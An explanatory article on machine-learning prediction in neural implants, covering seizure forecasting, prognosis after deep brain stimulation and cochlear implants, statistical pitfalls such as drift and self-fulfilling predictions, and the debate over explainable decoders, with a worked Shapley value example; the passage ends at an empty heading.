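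A trial at the Mayo Clinic in the United States is testing that riskier use, with forecasts guiding when patients take a benzodiazepine, a sedative that also suppresses seizures. The trial began in January 2026 and plans to enrol 12 people with under-scalp recorders, according to Mayo Clinic's *Optimizing Therapy in Epilepsy Using Seizure Forecasts Via EEG and Wearables*. *The FORESITE Study* describes the algorithms. Half of the drug remains in the body after about two days, so knowing the riskiest hour of the day doesn't help, and the forecasts rely on multi-day cycles.

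On earlier recordings from seven people in London, the cycle models achieved a sensitivity above 80% in four, with false alarms on fewer than half of days. Even in those four, this limit on false alarms would allow unneeded doses on a dozen days a month. The trial will assess safety and feasibility. A much larger trial would have to follow to establish whether doses timed by forecasts prevent more seizures than ordinary treatment.

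## Predicting the course of an illness, and why predictions stop holding

A patient learns within hours or days whether a seizure forecast was right. A prognosis takes months or years to check, and it often concerns something that happens to each patient only once, so researchers have far fewer outcomes to learn from.

Before surgery, a prognosis estimates whether a patient will benefit from an implant, which helps the patient and surgeon decide whether to operate. If the prognosis is wrong, the patient may have an operation that brings no benefit or miss one that would have helped. Once the implant is in place, a prognosis estimates whether the patient is recovering or relapsing, which helps the clinician decide whether to change the stimulation, add another treatment or wait. The clinician can usually revise that decision at the next visit.

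### Who will benefit from an implant

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the hearing nerve. Some users understand speech well afterwards, but others gain little. Demirtaş Yılmaz (2025), in *Prediction of Auditory Performance in Cochlear Implants Using Machine Learning Methods*, reviewed 59 studies and found accuracies as high as 96 to 99%. The studies set their models different tasks, from assessing people before surgery to cleaning up speech in noise, so these figures do not show which method is best. Most studies had small data sets or lacked clinical validation. The review is also limited because a single researcher analysed the studies and did not assess reporting bias.

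One of the reviewed studies used speech scores, age and hearing thresholds from 587 people to assess who was a candidate for an implant. Its model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The model correctly identified 92% of candidates (its sensitivity) and ruled out 100% of non-candidates (its specificity), while a traditional guideline had a specificity of 42%. Such a model could improve referrals, but the figures cover only who qualifies for the operation, not how well anyone would hear after it.

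In Parkinson's disease, deep brain stimulation improves movement more reliably than quality of life. In *Machine learning explains response variability of deep brain stimulation on Parkinson’s disease*, Ferrea, Negahbani and colleagues (2024) studied 63 patients in Tübingen, Germany. The patients filled in the PDQ-39, a 39-question survey of quality of life, before surgery and about 20 months after it. Quality of life had improved by a clinically important amount in 26 patients (41%) and worsened by a clinically important amount in 22 (35%).

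The team's model used 20 features, including age, the questionnaire score before surgery, the position of the electrodes and the strength of several brain rhythms. They trained it on 62 patients, predicted the change in the remaining one, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.49, compared with 0.36 for the questionnaire score before surgery on its own.

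A correlation of 0.49 is better than chance but gives little information about any one patient. The team measured change on a scale from −1 to 1. Predicting the average change for every patient would give a typical error of 0.35, and the model reduced this to about 0.30. A surgeon also could not use the model before operating, because its inputs include brain rhythms recorded during the operation and the amount by which doctors reduced each patient's medication afterwards.

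Two years later, the same centre published a larger study of 130 patients, *Age, emotional burden and deep brain stimulation electrode location shape Parkinson's disease* (Khoshnoud, Negahbani and colleagues, 2026). Of these patients, 49 improved, 42 deteriorated and 39 changed little. The researchers left out the 39 and trained a random forest to distinguish patients who improved from those who deteriorated. It was right for 70% of the patients in a held-out test set, whereas always predicting improvement would be right for 54% of the 91 patients. The model cannot predict that surgery will make little difference, which was the result for three in ten patients. Khoshnoud and colleagues describe its accuracy as "an explanatory rather than clinically predictive level of performance" and do not propose using it to select patients.

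Models that use only what doctors know before surgery have explained little of the variation in outcomes. In *Quality of Life after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, 15 preoperative variables explained about 5% of the variation in improvement among 138 patients (adjusted for the number of variables), and the result was not statistically significant. *Preoperative motor deficits and depressive symptoms predict quality of life* reports that depression scores before surgery explained 10% of the variation at six months.

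Whether patients appear to benefit also depends on when researchers measure the outcome. *Non-motor predictors of 36-month quality of life after subthalamic stimulation* followed 73 patients in Cologne, Manchester and London. Their quality of life had improved at six months, but they had lost part of that gain by 36 months, when 61.6% counted as non-responders. A model that correctly predicts benefit at six months could therefore mislead a patient who is thinking about the next three years.

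### Who is recovering

Some researchers are testing DBS for depression that has not responded to other treatments, and recovery is uneven. *Characterizing the therapeutic response to deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Crowell, Garlow and colleagues, 2015) describes a temporary and predictable worsening in patients' self-ratings before the benefit stabilizes. When a patient has a bad fortnight, the psychiatrist has to judge whether it is part of recovery, which calls for waiting, or the start of a relapse, which may call for more current.

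Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, looked for a signal that would help with this judgement. They implanted ten patients with a device that stimulated and recorded from the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain. After 24 weeks, nine had responded, meaning their score on the Hamilton depression scale had fallen by more than half. Seven were in remission. All ten received active stimulation, so the trial cannot show how much of this improvement the stimulation caused.

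Six patients had usable recordings, and five of them recovered in the typical way. The team labelled recordings from those five patients' first four weeks of stimulation "sick" and recordings from their last four weeks "stable response", then trained a neural network to tell the two apart. Each test used a patient whose recordings the network had not trained on. The area under the curve was 0.87, which means the network had an 87% chance of giving a randomly chosen "sick" recording a higher sickness score than a randomly chosen "stable response" one.

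Another model reduced the differences the network had found to a single number, which is high in illness and low in recovery. Week by week, this number agreed with the depression scale over 90% of the time, but the five patients in that comparison had also supplied the training data.

The sixth patient provided a cleaner test because the team had kept this person's recordings out of training. The patient was well at first and then relapsed. The marker crossed its threshold in week 12, five weeks before the relapse appeared on the depression scale, and it agreed with the scale in 75% of weeks overall. The team did this analysis afterwards, so nobody acted on the early warning, and one relapse is not enough to estimate how often the marker would give a false warning.

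In another patient, the marker indicated recovery well before the scale did. The psychiatrist attributed the high scores to anxiety and noted no change in the core symptoms of depression. The marker may have been the better guide to depression here, but a clinician who relied on it alone could have missed the anxiety.

Alagapan and colleagues also analysed facial expressions in videos of the weekly interviews. Both methods gave a similar week for when each of the five patients appeared to recover. *Affective bias predicts changes in depression during deep brain stimulation therapy* (Cui, Mocchi and colleagues, 2025) adds another possible measure, a patient's tendency to judge emotional material too negatively or too positively. Several researchers worked on both studies, and Alagapan and colleagues write that their marker still needs replication in an independent group.

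### Why accuracy falls with new patients

A percentage from a small study can be far from the true rate. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) reports that NeuroVista's algorithm for high-risk warnings met its criteria in 11 of 14 patients, or 79%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 49% to 95%, so the result is compatible with an algorithm that works for anywhere from about half of patients to nearly all of them.

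With ten times as many patients (110 successes in 140), the percentage would be the same, but the interval would be about a third as wide, roughly 71 to 85%. It would still account only for chance variation in which patients were sampled, not for differences between the trial's patients and those who might use the device later.

The test set in the larger Parkinson's study had only nine or ten people, a tenth of the 91 patients. If the model was right for seven out of ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 35 to 93%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The small sample is also a problem in the depression study. Several of its comparisons of the five typical patients have a p-value of 0.031, the lowest the test can give with five people. If each patient were equally likely to change in either direction, all five would change in the predicted direction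 with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32.

Information can leak from the test data into training through overlapping recordings, or when researchers use the test patients to choose the model's features. Ferrea and colleagues ranked their 20 features by importance, removed the eight weakest and ran the model again, which raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.55. If they used all 63 patients for the ranking, each patient's data helped choose the features later used to predict that patient's outcome. To avoid this, researchers have to repeat the ranking each time they leave a patient out. The 0.49 may also be a little high, because the team chose the best of several ways of summarising the brain recordings, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.49.

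The danger of choosing features that match seizures only by chance grows with the number of features considered. NeuroVista's engineers considered more than 5,000. If none of them were related to seizures, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still pass about 250. The engineers therefore checked their general algorithm on separate recordings from 49 patients before the human trial.

**Learned proxies.** A model learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, which may not be the illness. In the depression study, the recordings labeled "sick" were made earlier than those labeled "stable response", so anything that changes steadily in the months after surgery, such as healing around the electrode, could separate them just as well. The patient who relapsed is the best evidence against this explanation, because the marker rose as that patient became ill, whereas a marker of elapsed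 time should have fallen. The evidence would be stronger with more such patients, or with some who never recovered.

The questionnaire score in the Parkinson's studies may be a proxy too. Patients with worse scores before surgery tended to improve more. Part of this is regression to the mean, because people who fill in a questionnaire during an unusually bad period will probably score better next time, whatever happens in between. Ferrea and colleagues cite EARLYSTIM, a randomised trial that compared DBS with medical treatment alone and found that the starting score was correlated with later change in both groups. The score can therefore help predict who will feel better, but it doesn't show who will feel better because of surgery, which is what a patient deciding on an operation needs to know.

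Khoshnoud and colleagues tried to limit this problem by counting only changes large enough for patients to notice, but they acknowledge that this does not remove it entirely. Other researchers can easily overlook such reservations. *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 study by Ferrea and colleagues as showing that questionnaire scores and beta activity are "key determinants" of quality of life after DBS. Ferrea and colleagues had called their findings preliminary. They measured how much each feature contributed to a model's predictions, which does not establish that the feature causes the outcome.

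A model can do well on average but badly for people who are rare in its training data. The larger Parkinson's study began with 106 men and 44 women. Age mattered more to the predictions for men, and emotional distress more for women. A test set of ten patients would contain about three women, too few to show whether the model works for women.

The researchers had also excluded 20 of the original 150 patients as outliers, some for unusual scores on tests of thinking or depression and others for unusual electrode positions. Clinicians may most want help with patients like these. In the depression study, all five patients whose data were used to train the marker eventually responded, so the training data included no examples of the signal from someone whom stimulation does not help. All these models were also trained only on people whom surgeons had agreed to operate on, and their predictions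 may be wrong for people whom surgeons usually turn down.

### Drift

A model that passes a fair test can still lose accuracy later through drift.

Predictions can stop holding when a lead moves or when a clinician switches the stimulation to a different contact, leaving different contacts free to record. The Tübingen recordings suggest how much position can matter. Ferrea and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 when they used recordings from the electrode's whole path through the subthalamic nucleus, and 0.35 when they used only the contact that later delivered the stimulation. With 63 patients, some of this difference may be chance.

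Changes in medication can also make a decoder's predictions stop holding. Ferrea and colleagues cite research finding that Parkinson's drugs mainly weaken the lower part of the beta band, while DBS has more effect on the upper part. Their own patients took 32% less medication after surgery. An engineer might fit a decoder to total beta power before a patient's dose is cut. After the cut, lower beta may rise even though stimulation is controlling the symptoms, and the decoder would wrongly indicate that the patient is getting worse.

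Stimulation can also change the signal used to judge whether it is working. In earlier experiments in the operating theatre, brief stimulation for depression reduced beta power. Alagapan and colleagues saw the same early effect. In all five typical patients, low-beta power on the left side was below its pre-stimulation level during the first four weeks, but above it in the last four, when the patients were well. A decoder built on the operating-theatre result would have treated low beta power as a sign of success, and so would have classed these patients as unwell after they had recovered.

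Tiruvadi, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Oscillations Evoked by Subcallosal Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation*, found that stimulation also produced new oscillations in the recordings of six patients, which varied a good deal between patients. Alagapan and colleagues paused stimulation during recording to keep direct electrical interference out of their data. They consider this practical in a clinic because short pauses had no ill effects.

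Short tests can miss slow changes. *Deep brain stimulation modulates directional limbic connectivity in major depressive disorder* describes brain scans of nine patients with electrodes in a different place. After a year of treatment, the links between activity in several pairs of brain regions had strengthened or weakened. The same measure did not differ between active and sham stimulation over two weeks. A decoder could pass a two-week check and still need refitting within a year. A software update that refits it also changes the device the patient agreed to.

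### When a prediction changes the outcome

Clinicians act on predictions, and their actions change the outcomes later used to evaluate the model. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. Engineers who retrain on D(θ) get a new model, and using it changes the data again.

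Treatment can make an accurate model look inaccurate by preventing the outcome it predicted. Suppose a depression marker flags 20 patients, 15 of whom would relapse without a change in treatment. Their clinicians raise the stimulation current, and only five relapse. The share of warnings followed by a relapse falls from 75% to 25% because the treatment worked. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a hospital predicts that a patient will have to return and then prevents it.

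A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it forecasts. Suppose a clinic offers an implant to all 200 of its eligible patients. Half have a favourable brain signal, and 70% of these improve after surgery. The other half have an unfavourable signal, and 40% of these improve. Without surgery, 10% of each group would improve. A model trained on the clinic's records correctly predicts a 70% chance of improvement for the first group and 40% for the second. The clinic then decides to operate only on patients whose predicted chance is above 50%.

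| Policy | Improve, favourable signal | Improve, unfavourable signal | Total who improve | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery for everyone | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 110 | 0.65 |
| Surgery only if the prediction is above 50% | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 | 0.81 |

Thirty fewer people improve, but the model now separates good outcomes from bad ones much better, so a clinic that monitored only the area under the curve would count this as a success.

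The model predicted that 40% of the second group would improve, but only 10% did. This calibration error suggests that something has changed, but the staff may conclude that the model was too optimistic and retrain it on the new records. It would then correctly predict 10%, which would seem to justify withholding surgery. The records no longer include anyone with an unfavourable signal who had the operation, so nobody can learn from them that 40% would have improved with surgery.

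van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, set out when this can happen. They call a model self-fulfilling if its area under the curve stays the same or rises once clinicians use it, and harmful if the new treatment policy leaves some group of patients worse off. Their main example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in people with advanced cancer. A hospital reserves the treatment for patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would help most. They die sooner, as predicted.

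A rising area under the curve can be a good or bad sign, depending on what treatment patients received before. If the clinic had previously operated on nobody and began operating on patients with a favourable signal, the area would rise and more patients would improve.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on the treatment. A model that improves care should therefore lose some calibration. Their proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that clinicians previously treated everyone or no one. Real clinics are more complicated, so the proofs show that harm can go unnoticed, but not how often it does.

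The clearest medical examples come from intensive care. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery at best, and they and his family agree to withdraw life support. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis is wrong, no one will find out because Hans will have died. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* warns that such deaths can make prognostic tests look more accurate than they are.

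It is uncertain how often a poor prognosis is self-fulfilling. The review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reports that doctors often withdraw treatment within days of a severe brain injury. It cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who began with the lowest possible score on the coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that usually observed patients for at least a week. Some patients there stayed on treatment despite a poor prognosis, and none made an unexpected late recovery. This suggests that the hospital's predictions were seldom self-fulfilling, although the patients whose treatment continued may have differed from those whose treatment stopped.

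Graham (2020), in *Burying our mistakes*, proposes treating patients aggressively at first, even when their chances look poor, and withdrawing treatment once they clearly will not recover to a level they would accept. Clinicians can do something similar once a patient has an implant. If they stop stimulation because of a poor prognosis, they can restart it and see whether the patient improves. Nobody can test in this way whether a patient would have improved after an operation that a surgeon withheld.

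Researchers can also set aside a group of patients who receive no risk score, so that engineers can retrain the model on outcomes it has not affected. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss this approach in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Withholding the score is easier to justify if clinicians do not know whether it improves their decisions. If they have good evidence that it does, the patients without a score are losing something valuable and should at least know about the arrangement.

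Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen clinicians have access to the model and others do not. Comparing their patients' outcomes tests whether using the model helps, which no measure of accuracy can show. Such a trial needs many clinicians and patients, but the depression marker comes from a study of ten patients at one site.

### A frequency and a single patient

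A 70% chance of improving means that about 70 of every 100 patients given that prediction should improve, so one patient's outcome cannot show that the prediction was wrong. Researchers can check seizure forecasts for one person, because that person may have dozens of seizures. A prognosis for a first brain implant has only one outcome per patient, so researchers can check it only across many patients.

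The frequency also depends on which group a patient is counted in. In the larger Parkinson's study, 38% of the 130 patients improved. A man of 58 who feels little emotional distress about his illness belongs to an age group that improved more often and a low-distress group that improved less often, so no single frequency applies to him. A model combines the two facts into one number, using assumptions about how they interact that may not hold for him.

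Data from more patients reduces the error that comes from small samples, as the intervals for 14 and 140 patients show, but it may not close this gap. The number of patients needed grows quickly as each patient is described more precisely. Ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 groups, so even 10,000 patients would average fewer than ten per group. A model can work with fewer patients only if it is built on the assumption that patients who differ in some respects will still have similar outcomes.

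New kinds of measurement might help more than additional patients, but part of the outcome depends on events after the prediction, such as where the electrode ends up and how fast the disease progresses. More data from a biased source do not help. In the imaginary clinic, data from a million more patients under the new policy would confirm the 10% very precisely but provide no evidence of the 40%.

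Prognosis during treatment has the advantage that recordings from the same person accumulate. A clinician can compare a patient's signal this week with earlier good and bad periods, and see how it responds to a change in current. In the depression study, averaged over eight voltage increases, the marker moved towards recovery in the following week, while the depression scale showed no consistent change. Trials would be needed to show whether patients do better when clinicians adjust treatment by the marker.

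Even an accurate frequency is not enough to decide what a patient should do. Two patients with the same 40% chance of improving can reasonably choose differently, because one may fear brain surgery more than the other. *Medical futility and its challenges* calls the scores that intensive-care doctors use to estimate the risk of death "useful, but not authoritative" for decisions about one person, and adds that patients and families may value a 1% chance far more than healthy people would. Schopp and colleagues suggest showing clinicians a confidence interval with each predicted outcome, which would at least show when a figure is based on only a few cases.

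## Opaque decoders and the case for explanations

A confidence interval can show a clinician how uncertain a prediction is, but not why the decoder made it. Many ethicists and engineers think clinicians should not act on a decoder's output unless someone can explain it. Critics reply that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain, and that evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation.

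### Where opacity comes from

*Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026) traces opacity to complexity, trade secrecy and missing documentation. In a deep neural network, nobody can follow how the internal numbers combine to produce a warning. Developers may also fail to document how they cleaned the recordings or chose a threshold, so an engineer who joins later may be unable to reconstruct those choices.

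These problems need different remedies. A company can end secrecy by publishing its rule, and developers can keep better records. Neither step helps much with complexity, because a neurologist would learn almost nothing from a published list of ten million numbers. Most of the debate about explanations therefore concerns complex models.

Opacity also depends on the user's technical knowledge. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) uses a classification by Jenna Burrell that includes users' lack of such knowledge as a source of opacity. One doctor interviewed for *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) did not feel comfortable telling a random forest from a support vector machine, two common types of model. Full documentation would not make either model clear to that doctor.

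The decoder's input can be as hard to interpret as the model. Doctors know what age and blood pressure mean, but Schopp and colleagues point out that few have training in reading raw neural signals. A psychiatrist may learn little from being told that a decoder's output rose because of activity at 18 cycles a second on one electrode contact. Epilepsy specialists, who read EEG every day, are better prepared to interpret such signals.

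An opaque decoder can still be accurate, and transparency alone does not make a decoder useful. For example, anyone can understand a rule that forecasts seizures by the day of the week, but such forecasts never beat chance in the study by Proix and colleagues.

Opacity is also different from ignorance of how a treatment works, so explaining a decoder does not fill gaps in neuroscience. Adaptive DBS follows a simple threshold rule, but researchers still do not fully understand how the current relieves symptoms. Conversely, an opaque program could choose the dose of a drug that pharmacologists understand well.

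### The argument for requiring explanations

The argument that a decoder must be explainable before clinical use has three premises:

1. Clinicians should give a treatment only if they can justify it.
2. To justify a treatment, they have to give reasons for it.
3. The output of an opaque decoder gives them no reasons.

If all three are true, clinicians should not treat a patient based on an opaque decoder's output. Suppose a patient with a depression implant feels well, but a neural network predicts a relapse and the psychiatrist proposes raising the current. When the patient asks why, the psychiatrist can answer only that the network's score has gone up.

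Which premise is open to objection depends on what counts as a reason. If 90 of the network's last 100 warnings were correct, a new warning gives the psychiatrist a reason to expect a relapse, but the psychiatrist still cannot say what in the recording led to it. If a good record counts as a reason, the third premise is false for any decoder with a good record. If only an account of the decoder's workings counts, the second premise needs a defence, because doctors often justify treatments by their results.

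The least disputed premise is that clinicians must justify treatment. Durán and Jongsma accept it and hold that a physician needs reliable knowledge that a treatment is likely to help. But nobody can justify each burst from an implant that stimulates hundreds of times a day. The clinician has to justify the choice of decoder and the limits on its stimulation beforehand, and an explanation of a single burst comes too late to support that decision.

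Blackman reviews arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. By that standard, an opaque decoder is harder to defend in an implant that stimulates automatically than in software that flags recordings for a neurologist to check.

### The comparison with ordinary medicine

The philosopher Alex John London disputes that justification requires an explanation. In a passage that Schopp and colleagues quote, he writes that the opacity of powerful machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood, but they justify both drugs by their results.

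Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was wrong. By then, many women had undergone a more damaging operation than they needed.

Clinicians' judgement can also be opaque. An experienced neurologist may adjust a setting because a patient "looks wrong" and work out the reasons afterwards. The explanation may be sincere and still not describe what led to the decision. London argues that if hospitals accept opaque judgement from clinicians, they need a special reason to reject it from a decoder with a better record.

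Insisting on explanations can also lead to deaths. Suppose 100 patients relapse in a year, and an opaque decoder would catch 90 of the relapses and a simpler one 80, with the same number of false alarms. A clinic that chooses the simpler decoder misses ten more relapses. Some critics call a general preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice" for this reason. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. One argument for it is that accuracy helps patients only if clinicians use the output correctly. If psychiatrists ignore a third of the opaque decoder's warnings because they cannot make sense of them, they act on only 60 of the 90 relapses it catches.

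The comparison with drugs also has limits. A lithium tablet will contain the same compound next year, but the signal that reaches a decoder may drift. Doctors also have decades of experience with lithium in large numbers of patients, whereas the depression marker that Alagapan and colleagues developed has anticipated a single relapse. London himself holds that regulators should restrict a system to the tasks for which testing has established its accuracy. His argument therefore supports opaque decoders that have passed demanding trials, and few decoders in neural implants have done so.

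### Trust through reliability

Durán and Jongsma reject the premise that an opaque output gives no reasons. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff can be justified in trusting a dose even if they can't follow the calculation, provided they have good grounds for thinking the program is reliable.

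Those grounds come from outside the algorithm. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and test whether a result depends on an arbitrary choice in building the model. They can also look at the record of past successes and failures, and at how experts in the field judge the results.

The depression marker does poorly on these criteria so far, because no independent group has replicated it and no clinic has a record of using it. So reliabilism would not yet justify much confidence in the marker, whether or not anyone can explain it.

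Physicians can also accept a reliable result and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies will never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable result justifies a belief but is not enough to justify acting on it, because the right action also depends on the patient's values and on which risks are worth taking.

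Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling but reply that the line between what to believe and what to do is not always clear in medicine. For example, whoever sets the threshold for a relapse warning decides how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more relapse. A psychiatrist who sees the warning but not the score or the threshold receives that value judgement along with the evidence and may not notice it.

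Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about how much transparency their view needs. They present reliabilism as not requiring transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. In their reply to commentators, *Response to our reviewers*, they say that one of the most prominent worries is the use of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

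Explanations can be useful even when a decoder has a good record. If nine in ten of its warnings are right, the record does not show which one is wrong. An explanation would be valuable if it helped the psychiatrist recognise the wrong one, for instance by showing that the rise in the score came only from a contact with a loose connection. Researchers can test whether people make better decisions when they have an explanation.

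### Explaining a black box or building a clear one

Researchers can add an explanation to a complex model after training it, or they can build a model that people can follow from the start. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes Babic, Cohen and colleagues, who call the second kind "interpretable". An added explanation is a simpler function that "closely approximates the outputs of the black box", but the black box still makes the decision.

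The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that medicine should use interpretable models instead of adding explanations to black boxes. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If the explanation sometimes differs, it is wrong in those cases, and the user does not know which cases they are. An interpretable model has no separate explanation that could differ from it. If a model adds up eight features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, a user can check its output with a calculator.

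Durán and Jongsma ask whether such models would defeat the purpose of using AI, which is to find patterns too complicated for people. Rudin argues that simpler models often do as well once engineers have chosen meaningful features. The evidence from neural devices is mixed. Schopp and colleagues report in their review that support vector machines typically outperform simpler linear models, but that some engineers choose compact decision trees because implants have little memory and battery power. A hospital can find out whether a simpler model does as well in a particular device only by testing both kinds on the same patients.

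Durán and Jongsma also object that the program producing an added explanation may be as opaque as the model it explains, so users have to take the explanation on trust. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because engineers can check an explanation by changing a feature it marks as important and seeing whether the decoder's output changes. They can do this without understanding every step of the explaining program, and Durán and Jongsma would test a decoder in much the same way.

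People may also believe an explanation too readily, which is a harder problem. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current explanation methods a "false hope" for health care in the title of a 2021 critique. A coloured map of the contacts that influenced a seizure warning shows where the decoder found something, but not what it found. If the usual seizure site is highlighted, a neurologist may assume that the decoder detected epileptic activity there when it had picked up electrical interference.

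*Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review from another field, notes that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how clinicians interpret them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to critics that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand what a system does, justify their decisions and, working with the system, make more accurate ones. Whether a given explanation has these benefits for a given implant again needs to be measured.

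### Shapley values: a worked example

The most common explanation methods rank a model's features by their influence. An engineer can measure a feature's influence by shuffling its values among patients and seeing how much worse the model does. If shuffling the hours of sleep raises the error rate from 15% to 25%, the model relies on sleep. Such a ranking describes the model's behaviour across many patients but does not explain the result for any one of them.

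Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each player adds. The widely used method SHAP (Shapley Additive exPlanations) applies this idea to machine learning. In a decoder, it divides a single output among the features in the same way.

In a hypothetical example, a model estimates a patient's risk of relapse in the next month from a brain signal and hours of sleep. Its average prediction is 20%. For one patient, it predicts 40% from the brain signal alone, 30% from sleep alone and 70% from both, which is 50 percentage points above average. How much of that increase is credited to each feature depends on which is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

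| Order | Added by the brain signal | Added by sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signal first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| Sleep first | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The two values add up to the 50 points. For a model with *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only those features. The sum runs over every such set. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

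The result leaves out how the two features interact. The brain signal alone adds 20 points and sleep alone adds 10. The other 20 points appear only when both features are present, and the method splits them equally. A psychiatrist who sees "30 and 20" cannot tell that the combination matters, or that normal sleep would lower this patient's predicted risk by more than 20 points.

Shapley values also depend on how the software handles a missing feature. A trained model usually needs every input, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the predictions. This can create combinations that never occur in real patients, such as ten hours of sleep with the brain signal of someone who has not slept for days. The model's output for such combinations may be meaningless, but it still affects the Shapley values.

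A Shapley value does not show whether the prediction is right either. If the patient's true risk is 20%, the model's prediction is off by 50 points, and the software will still divide those points into 30 and 20.

The main limitation of the Shapley values is that they describe how the model uses its inputs, not what causes the relapse. Poor sleep may contribute to a relapse, it may be an early symptom of one, or a change in medication may cause both. The Shapley value could be 20 in all three cases, but treating the patient's insomnia would reduce the risk of relapse only if poor sleep were a cause.

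### The hormone that stood in for a drug

Schopp and colleagues interviewed clinicians, one of whom had worked with a start-up on a model in which a hormone level was a statistically significant predictor. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense from a clinical perspective" because the hormone level was a proxy for a medication that only very sick patients received.

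Patients with that hormone level did tend to be sicker, and a Shapley value could have correctly shown that the model relied on it. But it would be a mistake to read the hormone as a cause of the illness or a target for treatment, because changing its level would not make anyone less ill. As with other learned proxies, the prediction would also fail if doctors began giving the drug to patients with milder illness.

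Both sides of the debate can use this story. It supports the case for explanations, because the clinician could object only after learning which feature the model relied on. It also shows that the explanation achieved little alone. The data scientist and the clinician looked at the same finding, but recognizing the problem required knowing who received the drug.

A similar case outside neurology involved a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Its developers could see the problem in a more interpretable version and feared that a hospital would send such patients home. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. He is right about the prediction,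 but someone still has to notice when a hospital is about to misuse it, which is easier if they can see what the model relies on.

### How often researchers explain their decoders

Schopp and colleagues searched five databases in January 2025 for studies of closed-loop neurotechnology that used AI or other complex algorithms. Of the 161 studies in their review, 14 (9%) used an explanation method. Six used feature importance, four used SHAP, two used a related measure of feature relevance, and one used a method that highlights influential parts of the input to a neural network. The last was the study in which Alagapan and colleagues derived their depression marker.

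The 9% describes research papers, not implants in use. The review left out algorithms that only compare a signal with a threshold, the kind that approved brain stimulators use. It included devices worn outside the head, and 63 of the studies involved healthy volunteers. At least one of the 14 explained a model that predicted surgical complications from facts such as age and body mass index, rather than a decoder of neural signals.

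The figure also understates how many of the models people could understand. Thirty studies used linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that weights and adds up features, and such a model may need no added explanation. The 14 studies counted as using explanations may be an overcount, because several did not describe their methods that way and the reviewers decided among themselves what to include. The finding that few researchers apply these methods is probably sound, but it does not show that 91% of the decoders were opaque.

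Schopp and colleagues suggest that limited hardware, a fear of losing accuracy and disagreement about who needs which explanation have held the methods back. Small samples may be another reason. Fifty-three of the studies reported fewer than five participants. With so few, one unusual patient can change which feature ranks as most important, and the explanation may describe that patient's peculiarities rather than the disease.

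### What clinicians ask for

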